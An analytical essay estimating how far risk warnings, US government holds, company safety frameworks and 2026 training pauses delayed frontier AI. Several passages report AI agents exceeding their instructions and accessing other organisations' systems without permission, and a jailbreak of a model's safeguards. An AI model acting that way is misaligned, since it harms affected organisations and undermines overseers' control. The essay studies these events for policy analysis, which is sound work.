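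An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A full 90-day review would have delayed the same launch much more, by 73 days to 13 June.

In every version of this example, the company's own researchers can use the model from 1 March, because none of the rules in the table directly limits internal use. As with any late release, the next model won't necessarily be late too.

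### The holds of June 2026

There are very few documented cases of a US government order or request holding back a frontier model. The two best examples happened within a month of each other, and neither involved a law about AI.

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models Anthropic had unveiled a few days earlier. The ban also applied to foreigners living in the US, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details, but the company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

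Two weeks later the government let a small group of organisations use Mythos again. Fable returned on 1 July, the day after officials lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Its customers had been without it for 19 days.

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to only about 20 customers approved by the administration, and complained that this should not become the normal process. Techopedia, a technology website, adds that the Commerce Secretary had reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. The administration relented on 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration therefore delayed the public release by at most 13 days. The delay it caused may have been shorter, because OpenAI gave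 its own uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for releasing it in stages.

Both holds delayed customers, but they probably did little to delay more capable AI. OpenAI's staff could presumably keep using their model. Anthropic's development may have slowed slightly, because the directive also covered its foreign employees. If a third of its researchers lost access for all 19 days, and the new models had made them one and a half times as productive (both numbers are guesses), those researchers' output would have fallen by a third. The company would then have lost about 19 × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 2 days of progress. The true figure is probably lower, since those researchers could still use Anthropic's older models, which the directive didn't cover.

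Warnings did contribute to the holds. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's announcement that an earlier version of Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave a similar account on a podcast. He said that Amodei had come to Washington in April, announced that he had built a cyberweapon, and "got everyone really worried". Sacks wanted to blame Amodei, so he may have exaggerated Amodei's influence, but he conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning.

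Still, this warning was about hacking, and it came from a company that had a model to demonstrate it. A tool that could break into banks would have alarmed officials even without a decade of arguments about extinction. They would probably have reacted to Mythos even if Amodei had said nothing, though perhaps weeks or months later, after someone had misused it. A reasonable guess, not based on any calculation, is that risk advocacy accounts for between a quarter and a half of the delay.

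There is little evidence that the Fable hold made anyone safer. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the government's action. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, then tested Anthropic's fix and found that it stopped the technique in over 99% of attempts, according to Techopedia. Warnings about AI had helped create the center, and its finding may have shortened the hold by giving officials a reason to end it.

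Critics also disliked the lack of legal process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Bove reports that Anthropic promised afterwards to give the government early access to its future models. This should make sudden shutdowns less likely but could make short reviews routine.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report carried as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This might delay a safety check without delaying the release, which is close to the opposite of what campaigners for the institutes wanted.

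### European delays that had other causes

Europeans have often received AI products late, but most of these delays had nothing to do with fears of catastrophe and shouldn't be counted as effects of the warnings. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU that July, around a month later than planned, after the Irish privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe because of uncertainty over privacy law, and Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until the following spring, citing EU competition law.

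Italy acted nine days after the pause letter came out, but its complaint was about personal data and children's access, and it would very likely have made the same complaint without the letter. All these delays also affected sales in only one region, and the companies kept training models elsewhere. Almost none of the delay is attributable to advocacy about AI risk.

### Who reversed the rules

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, within hours of taking office. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the US and the UK both refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The US also dropped "safety"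 from its institute's name and gave it the task of resisting burdensome foreign regulation.

In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the idea, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by algorithms, a very different subject from that of SB 53. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

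Europe also retreated on AI regulation. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. The Trump administration lobbied against the Act.

Throughout this period, critics accused large AI companies of regulatory capture, saying they exaggerated the dangers of their products to win rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Altman's call for AI regulation before the Senate in May 2023 made the accusation easy to believe. But how the industry responded to actual bills is evidence against it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and most of the smaller rivals that the bill would supposedly have crushed would have fallen below its $100 million threshold.

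### Did the warnings provoke the backlash?

Kraus puts the influence of the Trump administration first among the causes of the retreat, followed by competition with China, pressure from industry, and AI's growing usefulness. He does not list warnings about catastrophe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so good that Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and politicians who had been worried about AI began to fear falling behind. France had turned against strict rules more than a year earlier, to protect a French company.

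Kraus describes one way advocates may have hurt their cause. Many Republicans had come to believe that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The confusion had some basis, because official documents from 2023 listed bias and misinformation alongside biological weapons. People worried about extinction had gained allies by sharing a label with people worried about bias, but in 2025 sharing it also drew hostility from those allies' opponents.

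SB 1047 probably provoked some of the opposition it met. Its potential penalties of millions of dollars gave companies and investors a reason to organise, and doing so left them with experience and contacts they could use in the next fight. But they would probably have entered politics anyway, with so much money at stake.

Even a real backlash would not necessarily have sped AI up. If warnings produce a law and the backlash repeals it, the result is roughly the world without warnings. The warnings backfired only if they left AI with fewer restrictions than it would otherwise have had. A ban on state AI laws with nothing in their place might have done that, but it failed. The repeal of Biden's order did not, since the order had only required reports. The lost time may be more serious, if governments that might have prepared calmly in 2025 were instead improvising in June 2026.

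### The return of regulation in 2026

Trump's position on AI changed a lot in 2026, though he wavered. On 21 May he called off the signing of the first draft of his new AI order, after the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that he said the US was ahead and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a weaker version twelve days later. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) still describes it as a sharp change of course for a president who had begun his term by abolishing the previous rules.

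The order expressly rules out compulsory licences for new models. Yet the directive against Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order, and the restrictions on OpenAI followed two weeks later. The administration had promised companies a voluntary system, then showed that it could still compel them when it chose. It finished the details of the voluntary system by 3 August, but an official would not tell CBS News what they were (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

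In mid-September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later, he signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as permission to press ahead as long as the companies policed themselves. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner.

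Trump made mixed statements about AI regulation in November. Early in the month, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg then quoted him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He would have had no need for a task force to manage the danger if he thought it was a hoax, so the warnings, or the incidents that seemed to confirm them, had evidently influenced him, but not enough to make him accept a binding rule.

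By then, Amodei was asking for binding rules. In his June essay, he argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test models above a compute threshold in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of research that could worsen the other three. Officials could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, a concern that events two weeks later seemed to justify.

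Amodei's November essay went further and proposed rules for work inside the companies. He listed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working within each company, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model. In the invented example above, the waiting period would be the first rule to stop researchers from using the finished model on 1 March. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also urged the government to provide for pauses in training.

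Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable in court for the harm they cause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, strongly agreed with both points.

Other proposals are stricter. Lifland and colleagues suggest the government could temporarily halt improvements to frontier models by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving little for capabilities work. They also suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is about nine months old. They think the government could impose such limits today with almost no preparation, which would make the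 lack of any binding limit a matter of political will.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The plan might well help Anthropic, which already runs many of the proposed tests and could meet the costs more easily than a newcomer. But Sacks's objection is about who would profit from the law. A rule that made the leading companies wait two or three months before using each new model in their research would still slow AI down, even if it also unfairly protected them from new rivals. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a rule.

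## What AI companies promised, and what the promises held back

While governments argued about binding rules, AI companies made their own promises. A promise can slow a company if it attaches consequences to test results. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must not release it until a particular safeguard exists. Under a stricter promise, the company must also pause the model's training until then.

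The delay depends on how late the safeguard is:

release delay = date the safeguard is ready − date the model would otherwise have come out

A promise to withhold a model until its safeguards are ready delays the release only if the safeguards are late. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, and tests show that it has reached the threshold at which the promise requires safeguards. If engineers finish a filter for questions about bioweapons in February, the promise causes no delay. If they finish it on 1 May, the company's customers wait two months, but if a rival releases an equally capable model on 1 April, the world waits only one month for a model that capable. A promise that scares managers into building safeguards early can therefore make a model safer without delaying its release.

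### Promises to disclose and promises to stop

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more signed later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, which cover testing, security and public reporting. The companies agreed to look for dangers that risk advocates had long worried about, such as help with weapons, hacking ability and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. None of the commitments was a promise to stop, so a company could have tested a model, found it dangerous, published the results and released it anyway without breaking any of them.

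At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations, including Musk's xAI and China's Zhipu, made promises that went further. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each organisation promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. But each organisation chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and it could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

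Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, allowed the company to pause development or deployment if protections were not ready, but the company could choose extra testing instead.

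### How well companies kept their word

The most detailed scoring of the White House commitments comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

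OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, and no company satisfied the item on helping citizens understand AI.

A zero meant that the scorers had found no public evidence, so a company with good but secret security could still get one. Other scores were too generous. Companies did very well on labelling AI-generated audio and images partly because many of them made no models that generate either, and passed automatically.

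The scores are also poor evidence about delay. Every company reported what its models could do, which it had commercial reasons to advertise anyway. Outsiders could not tell from these scores whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments make this clear.

In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits several lapses in compliance during the first year, including one round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing had made the tests worse.

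### Releases held back before 2026

AI companies were delaying or staging releases for safety reasons well before they had safety frameworks. These are the best-known cases:

| Model | What the company held back | Stated concern | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | The full-size model | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Almost 9 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020–21 | Access without a waiting list | Misuse by customers | About 17 months |
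| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022–23 | Any public release | Safety testing and fear of speeding up a race | More than 6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–23 | Any public release | Testing the model and making it safer | About 6 months |
| OpenAI's new voice mode, 2024 | A first release to some subscribers | Refusing harmful requests, along with technical capacity | About 1 month |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Weights that anyone could download | More safety tests | About 3 weeks |

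OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had released their own copy of the full model in August, so the public waited about six months for a model of that kind. OpenAI kept working on GPT-2's successor.

Holding back the first Claude is a better candidate for a delay that affected the whole field. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly because its founders feared starting a race. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November started one anyway. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the rush of investment might have begun up to about three months earlier, though nobody knows whether Claude would have caused the same excitement. Risk advocacy would deserve most of the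 credit for that delay, since the founders' fears helped cause it.

The other figures probably overstate the effect of safety concerns. OpenAI would have spent some of GPT-4's six months turning it into a product anyway, and a waiting list also helps a company that is short of computing power. Most of the stated worries were about fraud, abuse or disinformation, so warnings about catastrophe account for only part of that effect.

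None of these delays is known to have happened because a model crossed a threshold in a safety framework. The clearest case of a framework taking effect before 2026 came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It activated stricter safeguards and launched the model on the same day. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal model weights.

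### Anthropic gives up stopping alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the firmest promise to stop. The company would pause if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards for its level. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied by quoting the policy: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the exchange.

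The promise always had exceptions. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures, including protection against theft of model weights by most government hackers, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong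 case that it has contained the danger and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

Anthropic's main argument is that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It had also expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments. Instead, its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). A company that stopped work because of evidence like this might look alarmist.

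Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he helped design in 2023. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the matching security standards by then without pausing, "potentially for years". He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, because admitting that they had would have had such serious consequences. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result.

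Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

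When Anthropic rewrote its promise, it may have removed a large but unlikely delay. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would have kept the old promise and stopped for a year (both figures are guesses), the expected delay at Anthropic was about 18 days. The delay to the whole field would have been shorter, because Anthropic's rivals would have carried on.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company to stop building larger models.

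Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research group GovAI, were also unhappy at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that the old promise had made it more embarrassing to release a model without proper safeguards. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also welcome Anthropic's new duty to publish regular risk reports, which cover some models the public cannot use.

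OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises depend on their rivals' actions before Anthropic did. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a competitor had already released something similar. Google DeepMind had written in February that its use of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

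### Do promises matter if rivals do not wait?

If promises lapse whenever a rival continues development, they may never slow anyone. Karnofsky doubts that the companies would all slow down if they trusted each other to do the same. He thinks some developers close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also did not believe that a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own.

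Six months later, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's safety framework. The halt is at least a partial counterexample to Karnofsky's prediction, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next pretraining run.

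A company can stop without having promised to, but it still needs people who look for danger and have the authority to act on what they find. Safety frameworks helped create those jobs. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models harder to trick into helping with weapons. The work required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He has also seen employees argue against loosening a filter because the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

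Karnofsky's account is first-hand, but he is judging a project he helped to create. His account also shows that the frameworks changed safeguards more than schedules. Before 2026, the frameworks probably delayed frontier AI by days at most. They may have contributed more by making OpenAI's halt easier, since the company had already defined a dangerous level of hacking and was testing for it.

### Did the promises hold off the law?

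Congress never passed regulations covering what AI companies had promised the White House, but there is little sign that it would have done so without the promises. People often suspect that companies made promises to stop governments from passing laws. The Biden administration, however, called the White House commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same ground.

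California, New York and the EU have built on the promises by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice Anthropic started voluntarily. Karnofsky thinks it is much easier to pass a law requiring what companies already do. But this also limits what the laws can achieve. Companies were already publishing frameworks and had hardly ever stopped work because of them, and the laws don't require them to stop.

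The opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence for the suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Within months, all three opposed the bill, which would have turned a similar promise into law. They may have objected to other parts of the bill, or to one state setting the rules for everyone, but they were still more willing to promise restraint on their own terms than to let a court enforce it.

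Some people who want AI to slow down regret that safety researchers worked on company frameworks when they could have been warning legislators directly about the danger of extinction. Those warnings might have produced stronger laws, but few politicians showed much interest in slowing AI in 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to say how much more AI would have been delayed if researchers had put their effort there.

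## The training pauses of 2026 and how much delay they bring

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed six pieces of work, after years in which safety frameworks had stopped almost nothing. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated purpose |
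|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Secure its research systems and monitor more of its training |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
| Anthropic | Riskier parts of reinforcement learning, and some hacking tests | Several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July | Add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments |
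| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Add safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September | Reduce unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protect its model weights and improve alignment |

OpenAI's summer slowdown involved more than a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each job before resuming it. In early August it also slowed work on its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August many Astra jobs had still not moved to more secure systems, and the company was moving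 safety research first. It admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". But other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic revealed on 1 September that it had also stopped some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its product teams temporarily stopped building new features so that engineers could work on security. Most of the training had resumed by September, though some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

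OpenAI's September halt was shorter than the one in August but stopped more. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company then resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. So OpenAI's researchers had apparently spent the halt without their best AI tools. The public learned of the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

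In a different kind of case, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it had already trained the model. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the alarm. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

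Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one of the six that the company says was not a response to an actual or suspected incident. In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also announced that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

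### Why the companies stopped

The incidents are the simplest explanation for most of the pauses before November. A company whose software has broken into someone else's systems faces angry customers and possible lawsuits, so it would want to find and fix the fault whatever it thought about the risk of human extinction.

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to July's attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. Its fears about Astra's hacking ability did give it a second reason to slow down, since OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack. But its safety framework left it some choice. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out Astra being at the "Critical" level, and the framework allows OpenAI's leaders to reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

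Public pressure was also growing. OpenAI disclosed its first halt shortly after AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. The timing suggests a connection, but July's incidents happened at about the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. That was a convenient time to look careful, but OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and the company might have preferred to show off a new model there.

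OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to pause, which makes its stated concern about safety more believable. Liu reports that its revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. But financial trouble also gives a company a motive to present a failing training run as a safety pause, as online commenters suspected in August. AI models are often late for ordinary reasons, and problems with performance or infrastructure have caused delays at Google, Meta and xAI.

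Anthropic's delay raises the same suspicion. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Scarce computing power may also have made the decision easier. A company with more customers than it can serve loses less by postponing a training run, because it can sell them the computing time instead. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

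Even when an incident triggered a halt, earlier warnings could have made it longer. OpenAI's halt in August lasted fourteen days. If fixing the immediate fault would have taken five days had nobody ever warned about losing control of AI, the warnings account for the other nine days, an attribution share of 64%. If the fix would have taken twelve days, the share falls to 14%. Outsiders do not know which figure is closer to the truth.

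OpenAI's use of the pause suggests that the warnings had some influence. It expanded a system that monitors its models for destructive behaviour and for attempts to defeat safeguards, and it began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. A company that dismissed loss of control as science fiction might have just fixed the security hole and resumed training.

Warnings about AI risk plausibly account for between a fifth and a half of the delay from the halts that followed incidents. They probably account for well over half of Anthropic's pretraining delay, because no incident forced the company to act and its chief executive has worked on AI's risks since 2016. These figures are guesses, and they would be too high if either company was hiding a commercial reason.

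### Why six weeks can become three days

Pausing the training of one model does not stop AI research. Suppose Anthropic planned to begin pretraining on 20 November but begins 42 days later, on 1 January (both dates are invented).

During those 42 days its researchers can still use the best existing models to write code and help design experiments. They can test most of their ideas on much smaller models, as they would have done anyway, and use the chips set aside for the big run to do more of these experiments. By January they will have found improvements that would have come too late for a run starting in November, so the delayed model will also be somewhat better.

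The delay slows research mainly once the new model would have been ready to help. From then on, the researchers spend 42 days using the old model when they could have been using the new one. But they still have an AI assistant, so they lose only the extra help that the better one would have given them. A rough formula for this loss is:

research time lost = days without the new model × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

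If researchers would work 6% faster with the new model than with the old one, the company loses 42 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ 2.4 days of progress.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, used a much more detailed model to reach its median estimate of two to three days of milestone delay, or about 5 to 7% of the six-week pause. Even if the true delay were twice as long, it would be less than a week.

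Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. That could cost it a great deal of money but barely change when the world gets AI of a given ability. If a rival is already level with Anthropic, the world might see no delay.

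Slowing the leader can also slow the companies behind it. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would progress more slowly if American ones did, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A pause may therefore shrink the lead by less than the length of the pause.

OpenAI's 11-day halt in September may have delayed progress more than Anthropic's six-week one, because OpenAI's researchers lost their best models immediately, whereas Anthropic's kept theirs. If this cut OpenAI's output by a third, the halt delayed its progress by about four days. If older models were nearly as useful and output fell by only a tenth, the delay was about one day. Applying Lifland's 5 to 7% to the two-week halt in August gives a delay of less than one day, but this leaves out the wider disruption to OpenAI's research and the postponement of its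 largest run.

The security measures could have a larger effect than the halts that introduced them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. Suppose that those models account for a quarter of the company's research computing, so that monitoring uses another 5% of the total. If the company's computing power triples every year, it takes 16 days to grow by 5%, so monitoring would keep OpenAI's research roughly 16 days behind in computing power. Milestones would probably be delayed by less than that, because progress also depends on ideas, but the delay would continue for as long as the monitoring did.

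### How a waiting period adds up

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could slow AI much more than the six-week pretraining delay because it applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. Under the waiting period, researchers are always working with an assistant that is at least two weeks out of date.

The available estimates use the same forecasting model but different milestones. Lifland gives medians for AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and for AI that outperforms top experts and can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock use a later milestone, superintelligence.

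| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of most white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout AI's takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

"Takeoff" here means the period when AI speeds up its own development. The delays grow from left to right because an old assistant becomes a bigger handicap as progress accelerates. A model from two weeks ago is nearly as good as today's when AI improves slowly, but it may be far behind when AI improves quickly.

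A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Assume that the pace of research is proportional to the ability of the model that researchers are using, and that little changes during any one wait. Then:

delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(*M*)

Here *M* is the factor by which the pace of research has to grow before AI reaches the milestone, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the pace has to grow by a factor of 2.7, the delay is about as long as the wait. If it has to grow eightfold, a 60-day wait delays the milestone by about 125 days, because ln(8) ≈ 2.1. The forecasting model is far more complicated, so it is partly luck that this figure is so close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days. But the formula shows why the same wait delays distant milestones more than near ones.

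A longer wait causes less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. This is because a longer wait slows progress more, and a 60-day-old model is less outdated when progress is slower.

The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they do not confirm each other, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also warns that his figures for the longer wait are medians from wide distributions, and he calls it generous to assume that the wait would cover every small improvement. Amodei proposed the wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of models to its own researchers, each slightly better than the last, without triggering it.

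Anthropic's 14-day promise also does not bind OpenAI or Google. If one of them is close behind Anthropic and does not wait, AI development overall will be delayed less than Anthropic's own work.

The forecasting model also assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that such a takeoff will happen. If he is right, researchers lose less by using an older AI assistant, and a waiting period causes a shorter delay. But if progress depends more on large training runs and less on AI-assisted research, a six-week pause in pretraining could delay it by much more than three days.

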